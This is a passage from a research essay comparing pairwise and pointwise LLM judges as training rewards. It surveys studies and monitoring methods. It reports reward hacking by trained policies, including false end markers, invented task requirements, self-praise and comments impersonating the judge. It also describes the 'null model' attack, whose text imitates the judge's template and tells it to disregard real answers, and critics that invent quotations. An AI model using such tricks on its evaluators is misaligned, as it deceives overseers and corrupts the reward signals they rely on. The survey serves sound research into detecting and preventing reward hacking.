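The pairwise policy used false end markers, rewritten instructions and praise for its own answer. Unlike the pointwise policy in the essay example, it attempted the task in the team's published example.

In that example, the user asked for a short program. The policy wrote one, then restated the user's request with added formatting demands that its own answer met. On hard prompts, GPT-4.1 has to write its own answer before judging, and here its answer followed the invented demands. GPT-4.1 then criticized o3-mini's answer for ignoring them and rated the policy's answer significantly better.

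The pointwise policy used both false endings and self-praise, which don't depend on a second answer. Lowering the judge's opinion of a rival works only in a comparison. A pointwise judge that accepted the invented demands might raise the policy's rating from 7 to 9, but it would have no other answer to mark down. A pairwise judge that accepted them could fail a good rival answer for not meeting demands its writer never saw.

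The training reward also encourages this trick. An answer gains exactly what its rivals lose, so lowering their scores helps as much as improving the answer does. False endings may also be more useful in a comparison, because the judge has to work out where one answer stops and the other starts.

None of this showed up in the gold judge's verdicts. Results under the proxy and gold judges rose together, without the gap that usually indicates overoptimisation. The tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, a third judge with a different prompt. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another developer's judge would not have. The benchmark's other default judge is Gemini 2.5, but the team chose GPT-4.1 because its results are more stable and easier to reproduce.

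### Constant answers that win comparisons

Two years earlier, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that text with no useful content could win pairwise benchmarks. They submitted "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the user asks. The best one had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about the same as the best real model.

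Constant answers containing only a request for a high grade or a claim to meet every criterion won less than 1% of the time. The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. It included an instruction to disregard the real answers and a fake comparison in which the task was to output nothing and both answers were empty. Since the two empty answers were identical, the judge's existing bias toward the first answer determined its choice.

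Zheng and colleagues designed the text to win from either position, so judging each pair in both orders did not stop it. The hand-written version had a raw win rate of 59.5%, which the length correction raised to 76.8% because the text was short. Adding a prefix found by random search raised the corrected rate to 86.5%. The researchers tuned the prefix on public instructions, without using the benchmark's own.

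The attack required people who knew the judge's template and could query the judge repeatedly, whereas in the Meta and Yale experiment, reinforcement learning found related tricks from the reward alone. Judges that rate one answer at a time can also be fooled. The 2024 text scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a benchmark that uses such ratings. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, describes a training run in which the policy's answers shrank to stock phrases for introducing a solution. The judge kept marking them correct even though it had the right answer to compare them with.

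### When the gold judge does not reason

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also trained policies on pairwise judges, using short-story writing as the task, and found that the non-reasoning judges usually did better. The gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had more votes. It judged without reasoning. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of stories it had labelled.

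The Meta and Yale researchers trained the policy with an online form of DPO. The current policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, the researchers left the pair out. Otherwise, they trained the policy on the result with the DPO loss.

To track progress, the researchers saved the policy's stories every ten steps, then collected pairwise verdicts on them and fitted Elo ratings separately for the training judge and the gold judge. The ratings give a proxy curve and a gold curve, neither of which depends on a single opponent, but they also restore a scalar score for each snapshot of the policy.

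At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did. But policies trained against the non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight matched settings. Their average advantage was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. Five of the eight differences were statistically clear.

The experiment showed overoptimisation. By the end of training, gold ratings had fallen from their peak by an average of 60 points with non-reasoning judges and 130 with reasoning judges. In one comparison, a policy trained on a 4B reasoning judge peaked at 803 and ended at 501, while the same policy trained on an off-the-shelf version of that judge ended at 542.

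Training on the most accurate judge did not always produce the best policy. Even among versions of a single judge from different points in its training, one with 79.2% agreement produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

In both experiments, the winning judges were those that most resembled the gold judge, although the results seem to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did better, while those that had learned to reason without it failed. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that answered immediately, so their reasoning judges had no gold reasoning to copy. They acknowledge that part of the non-reasoning judges' advantage could come from preferences shared with the gold judge.

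An outside check gives that suspicion some support. A larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training in two settings, and chose those from training with non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases. Stories with high gold ratings could also be very repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated policy's stories began with the same line.

### Pairwise judges in published pipelines

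Several developers have trained released models on pairwise judges, and most of them keep some element fixed while the policy trains. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, describes a judge with 235 billion parameters that reasons about two answers, then scores the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

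The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16, each judged in both orders. An answer's basic reward is the average of its scores from its two matches. If two answers have equal scores, the ranking separates them:

first answer: score + (3.5 − ranking)

second answer: score + (ranking − 3.5)

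If both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, the first answer gets 5.5 and the second gets 2.5. Their total is still 8, so the tie-break doesn't change the group's mean helpfulness score, which can rise or fall during training. The pipeline therefore has a reward curve even though it compares answers. But because the scores come from a comparison, a trick like the invented demands could raise one answer's score and lower the other's.

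The judge sees only the final answer. NVIDIA found that the policy's hidden reasoning grew rapidly during training, so it adjusted the rewards to favour answers whose reasoning and text were shorter than those of others in the same group. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

Later models in the family changed which answers the judge compares. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) returned to judging every pair to get a better training signal, and kept the score averaging and the length adjustment. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) stopped comparing the policy's answers with each other. Its judge compares each answer with one fixed response from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, and averages scores on several criteria.

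Gemma's response to a given prompt never changes, so its scores should stay roughly level throughout training. A steady fall would suggest that the policy was gaining by making Gemma's response look worse. Overseers could not use this check if the opponent's responses changed during training.

Shopee, an online retailer, used a simpler fixed comparison for its model CompassMax-V3-Thinking. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that the company trained a judge and froze it before reinforcement learning began. When a prompt has a reference answer, the policy earns 1 if the judge finds its output at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. The mean reward on these prompts is the share of outputs judged to match or beat the reference, and its meaning stays the same throughout training.

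Other researchers have moved further toward either pointwise or pairwise judging. *IRPM* (2026) returns to pointwise judges, partly because of the computation needed to compare every pair. *Think-RM* (2025) trains directly on pairwise verdicts and never recovers a score for a single response. When the judge only names a winner, the method divides the verdict by the length of the judge's reasoning, on the assumption that long reasoning indicates a close call. A win after 200 tokens of reasoning therefore counts five times as much as a win after 1,000. This rewards a policy for making its wins look obvious, and false requirements might do that very well.

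In some pipelines, the policy judges its own answers. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot trained Kimi K2 this way on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The model ranks its answers by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. Two of the criteria are meant to prevent reward hacking. The first forbids opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, and the second forbids explaining why the answer is good. The second rule targets the self-praise that Liu and colleagues later found. It is narrower than their general warning against adversarial outputs, so it may be easier for a judge to apply.

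Moonshot acknowledges that the rules can favour confident answers where caution would be better, because they also discourage disclaimers and hedging. As a further safeguard, the company keeps updating the judge during training, using tasks whose answers a program can check. An early audit of the judge would therefore not cover its later versions, as with P3O. Moonshot also reports a check that involves no language-model judge. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users.

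*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies self-judging to software agents. The policy compared only attempts that had already passed all the tests, which limited what it could gain by misjudging them. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared the policy's verdicts on 200 pairs with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and fell somewhat towards the end. This check can reveal drift in the judge, but it would miss an exploit that works on both models.

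## Are comparisons harder to fool than scores?

Pairwise judging might help defend against reward hacking because the judge can compare a wrong answer with a correct one and look for the step where they diverge, instead of having to find the mistake from the wrong answer alone. A persuasive wrong answer should then win less often. The Meta and Yale experiment couldn't show whether this works, because the policy's adversarial outputs fooled the gold judge as well as the training judge. Mathematics problems with known answers allow a better test, since a program can check each final answer.

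### A stronger policy and a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition problems for strong school students. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 67% of the validation problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the set-up imitates an older model supervising its more capable successor.

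In the baseline, the judge read one solution and gave eight independent verdicts on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

They measured hacking by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts carry no information about correctness. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects, then

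MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 incorrect ones. Its MCC is 0.69. If the policy then learns to make nearly every solution look correct, and the judge accepts 69 correct and 27 incorrect solutions, the MCC drops to 0.20. The share of correct verdicts falls only from 87% to 72%, because a judge that accepted everything would still be right 70% of the time.

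In the baseline runs, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy claimed authority, skipped steps, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

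### Two solutions side by side

In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two of the policy's solutions to the same problem. The solution the judge chose earned a reward of 1, and the other earned 0. The policy hacked this pairwise judge faster than it hacked a single-solution judge, contrary to the researchers' hopes. The researchers had cut the baseline from eight verdicts per solution to seven so that the number of judgements was equal.

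Their explanation is that comparisons train the policy more efficiently towards whatever the judge prefers, but don't help the judge pick out correct solutions, because its preferences also depend on things other than correctness. They call the experiment preliminary. It had no separate validation problems, and they didn't analyse the solutions closely, so it isn't clear which tricks led the judge to prefer a solution.

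Simple arithmetic makes the explanation plausible. If a policy solves every problem 70% of the time, and its attempts are independent, only 42% of pairs contain one correct and one incorrect solution. The other 58% contain two correct or two incorrect solutions, a share that grows if some problems are harder than others. The judge still has to pick a winner in those pairs, so it must rely on something other than correctness. A pointwise judge that accepts two correct solutions gives them equal rewards, so the policy learns nothing from their difference in style.

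Gao and colleagues found that gold quality depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The pairwise policy may therefore have declined faster because it followed much the same path as the baseline in fewer steps. If so, stopping it earlier would have avoided the extra damage. Matching the two methods by number of judgements doesn't rule this out.

### Debate

A second solution helps the judge only if it is right where the first is wrong. The policy writes each solution without seeing the other, so neither addresses the other's mistakes. Debate, the main method that Kenton and colleagues tested, adds a critic that reads the solution and writes a short argument against it. The judge reads both before giving its verdicts. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. One model plays both roles, with different prompts,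 and training improves both at once.

Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.6% with the baseline, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when a program rewarded correct final answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer than with the baseline, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The researchers consider this stability more important than the two extra points, because developers without known answers can't tell when a run is about to decline and should be stopped.

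The difference in peaks is less certain than it looks. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to one problem as independent evidence. The figures also pool three baseline runs and four debate runs with different word limits and prompts, while the 77.3% comes from a single run.

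Slower training may account for some of the stability. Debate used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the debate runs and held, so the solver had plenty of time left to start hacking. Late in training it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't impersonate the judge.

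The result depends on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to hacking of the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. Even with a limit, the critic came to quibble over ambiguous wording and rarely conceded that a solution was right, although its usual prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. A subtle error may also take more than 150 words to explain.

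The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its reply to under fifty words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Debate still preserved the judge's MCC better than the baseline did, and adding a turn for the solver to answer the critique helped further. The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge.

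Debate gives each solution a numerical reward, but a flat reward curve may only mean that the solver and the critic are improving equally. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. Later solvers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics won more often against a fixed solver until about 25%. The same judge decided these matches, so the results measure skill at persuading that judge, which may differ from skill at mathematics.

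A critic had to train alongside the solver for debate to work. In preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than the baseline.

### Self-play against a judge without reference answers

Scoring one answer at a time is not in itself a safe alternative to comparing answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school maths problems from GSM8K and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It accepted or rejected each answer separately, without comparing it with another. Each DPO training pair then combined an accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem.

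After two rounds of training, the judge passed 94% of answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. There was no such inflation when the winner of each pair was chosen using the true answers, so the judge's rewards caused it, not DPO itself.

Accuracy was low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a weak policy leaves more room for hacking. When the model reasoned freely and started with an accuracy of 0.84, the gap after self-play was only 0.09. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs.

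Judges that had taken no part in the training accepted the new wrong answers too:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Zhou argues that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If self-play makes wrong answers more plausible, every judge becomes more likely to accept them, and so does any panel that counts an extra vote in favour as a reason to accept. Requiring unanimity only means that an answer must look more plausible to be accepted. The judges' errors overlap, but even if the three judges in the panel had made independent mistakes at their final rates, they would still have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers.

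Training against the unanimous panel raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by the separate 14B judge from 56% to 85%.

The repair makes the judge solve the problem before assessing the policy's answer. Zhou first instructed the judge to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in a smaller test set of 128 problems. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, that share fell to 1.2%. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about equally well. When used as a training reward, this blind version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. It prevented hacking but hardly changed the policy's accuracy.

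The repaired judge compares two answers, which partly supports the original hope that comparisons are harder to fool than scores. But it writes the second answer itself, so the policy can't use the same trick in both. Hiding the policy's text until the judge has finished its own answer seems safer. In the Meta and Yale experiment, GPT-4.1 also wrote its own answer first, but it could see the policy's text, and its answer followed the demands the policy had invented.

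This fix needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, compared with 20% for the same model acting as the policy without reasoning. When a judge supervises a stronger model, the policy has the advantage instead. The judge in the DeepMind experiment solved 67% of its problems, so under the same rule it would reject correct solutions to about a third of them. In a test on programming problems, an 8B judge was harder to fool when it wrote its own solution first, but a 1.7B judge became slightly easier to fool because most of its solutions were wrong.

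### Better results in images and chat

The strongest claim for comparisons comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with several pointwise reward models. With HPSv2, scores kept rising as the images became garishly oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. Neither problem appeared when a model instead compared eight images in pairs and each image's reward was its win rate.

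Wang and colleagues blame a step in GRPO that divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If eight similar images score between 3.10 and 3.12, this division makes the gaps between them count as much as gaps of a whole point. They argue that win rates avoid the problem by spreading out between 0 and 1.

This explanation seems incomplete, because the method also divides win rates by their standard deviation. If eight images have a strict ranking, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7. The top image is then always 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, even if all eight are nearly identical. Win rates do limit the effect of one extreme score. With pointwise rewards, a single image that fools the reward model can be as much as 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, which pushes the policy harder towards whatever made that image score highly.

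Wang and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of the reward's form from that of the model supplying it. They took UnifiedReward's ordinary scores, ranked the images in each group by score, and trained on the resulting win rates. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, although no model had compared two images. On the paper's own benchmark, which tests whether images match their prompts, ordinary scores gave 63.6, win rates computed from those scores gave 64.3, and the pairwise model gave 69.5. Most of the benchmark gain therefore came with the change of reward model, but converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates was enough to provide much of the protection against dark images.

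This result is useful for oversight because a developer could train on win rates computed from a scalar reward model and still log the scores, audit them and check them for reward hacking.

The evidence of hacking here is mostly visual. The HPSv2 policy produced oversaturated images but still outscored the original model on all four automatic measures of image quality, so a developer who watched only those measures would have missed the hacking.

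Comparisons also had an advantage in chat training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and judge on a thousand open-ended prompts. The policy wrote eight answers per prompt. In the pointwise version, the judge scored each answer alone. In the comparative versions, it read two or three answers together and scored each from 0 to 10, and each answer's reward was its average score. The "pivot" version compared every answer with one chosen at random from the group.

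| Judging during training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pairs with a pivot | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All groups of three | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs beat pointwise scoring throughout, but it also used several times as many judgements, so some of the gain may come from averaging out the judge's noise. The pivot version, which used fewer comparisons, gave smaller gains. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't measure hacking, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded the benchmarks by comparing answers, so a trick that works on pairwise judges in general would have raised these scores too.

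The mathematics experiments used pointwise rewards. Training with a 32-billion-parameter judge that had no reference answers raised the same small policy's average on five competitions from 35.2% to 43.4%. The judge was far larger than the policy, the reverse of the DeepMind setup. In Wang's judge-hacking runs on GSM8K, more accurate judges also tended to be harder to fool.

### Real differences and distractions

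Two studies of judges on fixed material seem to contradict each other. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, found comparisons more accurate than scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found comparisons much easier to distort than scores.

Yu used a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. A program described 2,046 stretches of flight in words, and two Gemini models scored the descriptions from 0 to 10, ranked them in groups or compared them in pairs. The simulator's own reward determined which stretch was better. With ties counted as half right, the weaker Gemini model was right 57.1% of the time when it scored and 65.2% when it compared pairs. The stronger model was right 55.3% and 66.0% of the time.

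Ties explain a good deal of this gap. About half of the pairs received equal scores, which count as random guesses. The published figures imply that the better flight had the higher score in about 63% of the remaining pairs for the weaker model and 61% for the stronger one. These rates are not far below the accuracy of direct comparison, although the pairs with unequal scores were probably easier than average.

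Tripathi and colleagues had four open models judge pairs of chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, and the judges evaluated the pair again. Their verdicts flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases when they scored the answers separately. Some rewrites may have improved the answers, so not every flip was necessarily a mistake.

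The second test is cleaner because a program confirmed that both answers followed all the formatting instructions, which were the only thing the judges were supposed to assess. Judges gave the two answers identical scores in 85 to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties.

Together, the two studies suggest that comparisons are more sensitive than scores to small differences of every kind. That makes comparisons more accurate when the difference between two answers is real, but easier to sway when the difference is only a confident tone. It would also explain why pairwise training hacked the judge faster in the DeepMind experiment. When two answers get equal scores, the policy can't learn from the small differences between them, whether those are improvements or steps towards a trick.

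As in the Meta and Yale experiment, the judge's accuracy on fixed material poorly predicted the results of training. Yu trained landing policies on rankings from the weaker Gemini model, with the added requirement that the craft finish on the left half of the pad. In a test before training, the judge picked the left-hand landing 98% of the time. Yet every flight in the first five runs crashed, because early in training the judge was mostly comparing crashes, and the descriptions left out the speeds that distinguished them. With fuller descriptions, nearly all flights that didn't crash finished on the left, but only 27% of flights landed, compared with 92% when the true objective decided the comparisons.

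### Why the results differ

These experiments differ greatly in what the policy can show the judge. A policy that writes solutions can address the judge, impersonate it or misstate the task. The landing policy can't do any of this, because a program writes the descriptions, and an image model can do so only in limited ways. Both can still exploit a judge's tastes, but they can't argue with it, so their results are weak evidence about persuasive text.

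The tasks also differ in how often a comparison has a right answer. One of two images or chat answers is usually at least a little better, but two solutions to a maths problem often have the same final answer. The judge can then only reward presentation. Allowing ties might help, but not much if the judge almost never declares one.

The studies also measured success differently. Kenton et al. and Zhou checked their policies against known answers. Aggarwal et al. relied on other language models, and Wang et al. on language models, learned quality measures and how the images looked. If those measures share the training judge's preferences, they favour whichever method satisfies that judge more efficiently.

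Of the experiments that trained policies, only the preliminary one at Google DeepMind gave the same judge single solutions in one arm and pairs in the other, and checked the outcome against ground truth. Because of this design, it deserves more weight than a brief appendix normally gets, but it covers only one judge, one policy and one kind of problem.

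## Finding a preference model's errors without a reward score

Kenton et al. and Zhou could measure hacking because a program checked the final answers. For most open-ended prompts, only people can judge which response is better, and developers can afford to have them judge only a small share of comparisons. An auditor with a scalar reward model can narrow the search by scoring every response and reading those with the highest and lowest scores. A preference model compares responses in pairs, and there are far too many pairs to run them all, so the auditor needs another way to choose which ones people should check.

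### A game that searches for disagreement

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trains two language models to write such pairs. It starts with five preference models, each trained on a separate part of one dataset. Models trained on similar data should agree about familiar responses but may disagree about unfamiliar ones. The variance of their predictions measures this disagreement. If the five models predict that response y beats y′ with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.052. If all five predict 0.6, the mean is the same but the variance is zero.

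One policy, the Leader, writes a response to a prompt. A second policy, the Follower, reads the prompt and the Leader's response and then writes a rival response. The Follower's training maximises the variance and the Leader's training minimises it:

min over Leader, max over Follower: average of Var(x, y, y′)

Here x is the prompt. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, because one player moves first and the other sees the move. In Nash learning, by contrast, neither policy sees the other's response. Both players also pay a penalty for drifting from their reference policies, and Formenti and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the Follower's probability of writing y′ is proportional to

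reference probability of y′ × exp(disagreement / τ)

The experiments used τ = 0.0005, with disagreement rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so at equilibrium a rival response with 0.001 more disagreement would gain a factor of e², or about 7.4. The Leader moves towards responses that leave little disagreement for the Follower to exploit.

The researchers also trained the Leader because a Follower facing a fixed Leader might learn only that Leader's quirks. On IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, a Follower trained against a learning Leader satisfied 46.0% of the instructions, compared with 38.5% for one trained against a fixed Leader.

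The game is meant to find what Formenti and colleagues call adversarial triplets. A triplet, made up of a prompt and two responses, is adversarial if the average prediction of the five models favours one response, people favour the other, and people's preference is more than ε away from 50%. With ε = 0.3, for instance, more than 80% of people must prefer the response that the models rank lower. The margin ε excludes near-ties, where a reversed preference does little harm.

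Training can't reward adversarial triplets directly because people haven't yet judged the new responses. It rewards disagreement between the models instead, which depends only on their outputs. If models trained on similar data give very different answers, the data probably didn't determine the answer, and the models' average is more likely to be wrong. Formenti and colleagues call this connection heuristic, since the models can all agree on the wrong response or disagree while their average is right.

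### How well disagreement predicted error

The gold judge, a language model called DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled 89,625 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. Each of the five preference models started from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained on about 10,000 of these labels. The researchers then tested the five models together on 37,614 pairs from unseen prompts.

The average prediction agreed with the gold judge on 92.0% of pairs in the lowest-variance tenth, but on only 59.4% in the highest-variance tenth. Variance distinguished errors from correct predictions with an AUC of 0.670. Someone who checked only the highest-variance tenth would find errors in 40.6% of those pairs, compared with 24.3% overall, but would catch only about a sixth of all the errors.

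Formenti and colleagues also ranked the pairs by how close the average prediction was to 0.5, a simpler measure that predicted errors better than variance did. Its AUC was 0.707, and 47.5% of the tenth of pairs closest to 0.5 were errors. But it fails as a training target because the Follower can copy the Leader's response. Every model then returns 0.5, which is the highest possible uncertainty on this measure, while the variance is zero. An auditor who only wants to sort existing pairs should therefore probably use closeness to 0.5, and keep variance for training a policy to write new pairs.

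### What the trained policies found

The Leader and Follower also started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained for 500 steps on 2,000 prompts. Formenti and colleagues compared them with the same two policies before training. They flagged a pair if its variance was high enough to rank in the top tenth for the untrained policies. To measure reversed preferences, they had the gold judge compare 1,600 pairs from each set of policies, 11 times per pair and in random order.

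| Measure | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |
| Pairs flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Pairs flagged and reversed | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Pairs flagged and clearly reversed (ε = 0.3) | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| All reversed pairs, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of pairs that were both flagged and reversed. In one high-variance pair, the prompt asked how many 30-piece packs of cutlery, split equally between knives, forks and spoons, would provide 50 spoons. The Leader reached the right answer, 5, through nonsensical reasoning. The Follower divided 50 by 3 and wrongly answered 17, but explained this clearly in two sentences. The pair is useful to show an annotator because judging it requires choosing between correctness and clear explanation.

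The last row of the table is less favourable. The untrained policies produced reversed preferences far more often, perhaps because they wrote similar responses that were hard to rank. Reversals made up 29.7% of the trained policies' flagged pairs and, inferring from the table, about 44% of the untrained policies' flagged pairs. This difference matters because human labels usually cost much more than generated text. With a budget of 1,000 labels, a developer would find roughly 300 errors among the trained policies' flagged pairs, 440 among the untrained policies' flagged pairs, and 340 by labelling the untrained policies' pairs at random. Counting only clear reversals narrows the gap between the two flagged sets to about 22% for the trained policies and 26% for the untrained ones.

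The game therefore saves work on generation but not on labelling. It might still be worthwhile if the errors it finds are more useful for retraining than ordinary ones. Formenti and colleagues leave open whether correcting the errors found by the game makes the preference model more robust.

The Leader was a reasonable policy, even though its training had only discouraged disagreement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash preferred its responses 54.9% of the time over those of a policy trained by Nash learning. The Nash policy had trained for 63 steps with larger batches, while the Leader had trained for 500 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about which objective is better.

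### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement among the five preference models can't reveal an error that they all share, as Afrin and Shihab proved for ensembles of scores. Training in the game also steers the Follower away from such errors and towards responses on which the models disagree, because the Follower earns nothing for a response that all five misjudge in the same way.

Averaging the five models improved accuracy only slightly, which suggests that shared errors were common. Individual models agreed with the gold judge on 74.1 to 75.2% of pairs, and their average agreed on 75.7%. Independent errors would mostly have cancelled in the average. Some of the remaining disagreement must be noise in the gold labels, but the five models also started from the same Qwen model, and separate training data can't remove a bias they inherited from it.

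Disagreement among the models also doesn't show whether any of them overrates a response. Ordinary training moves a policy towards responses that its evaluator overrates, whereas the Follower may write a response that most of the models dislike. Formenti and colleagues tried adding a reward for rival responses that one chosen model preferred to the Leader's. This produced about as many high-disagreement pairs and seems closer to what an auditor of a single preference model would want.

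The experiments used small models and fairly simple tasks. The gold judge was also a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so an error here means a disagreement with that model, not necessarily with what people prefer.

### Splitting margins into scores and cycles

An auditor can try to recover a score for each response instead of searching for doubtful pairs. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows how to split a table of pairwise margins into a part that fits differences between scores and a remainder made up of cycles. The method finds the scores that minimize the sum of squared errors between their differences and the margins.

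Suppose a preference model gives log-odds of 1.0 for y1 over y2, 1.0 for y2 over y3, and 0.5 for y1 over y3. When the table contains every pair, each response's score is the sum of its margins over the others, divided by the number of responses:

y1: (1.0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5

y2: (−1.0 + 1.0) / 3 = 0

y3: (−0.5 − 1.0) / 3 = −0.5

Subtracting the score differences from the margins leaves the cyclic part:

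| Comparison | Margin | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y2 over y3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y1 over y3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sum of squares | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The −0.5 in the third row favours y3 over y1, so the remainder is a cycle of strength 0.5 in which y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1. The score part and the cycle are perpendicular, so their sums of squares add up to the total. The scores account for 1.5 of the total 2.25, or two thirds.

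The model's original preferences all fit the order y1, y2, y3. It gives y1 a 73% chance against y2 and a 62% chance against y3, and gives y2 a 73% chance against y3. But y1 should beat y3 by more than it beats y2, and counting three-way cycles would miss this. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a count, the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest number possible. Eight responses make 56 triples, of which at most 20 can be cyclic, so five cycles give a coefficient of 0.75. For the three responses here, the coefficient is a perfect 1, even though a third of the squared margin is cyclic. The count has the advantage of needing only winners and losers, without log-odds.

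### What each part tells an auditor

The score part restores a ranking and a number for each response. But the scores in a full table always average zero, just as win rates within a group always average one half, so they can't show progress on their own. To track progress during a training run, a developer would have to include a fixed set of older responses in every table and measure how much higher the new ones score. Raychev and colleagues used Elo ratings in a similar way, with saved stories from different stages of training.

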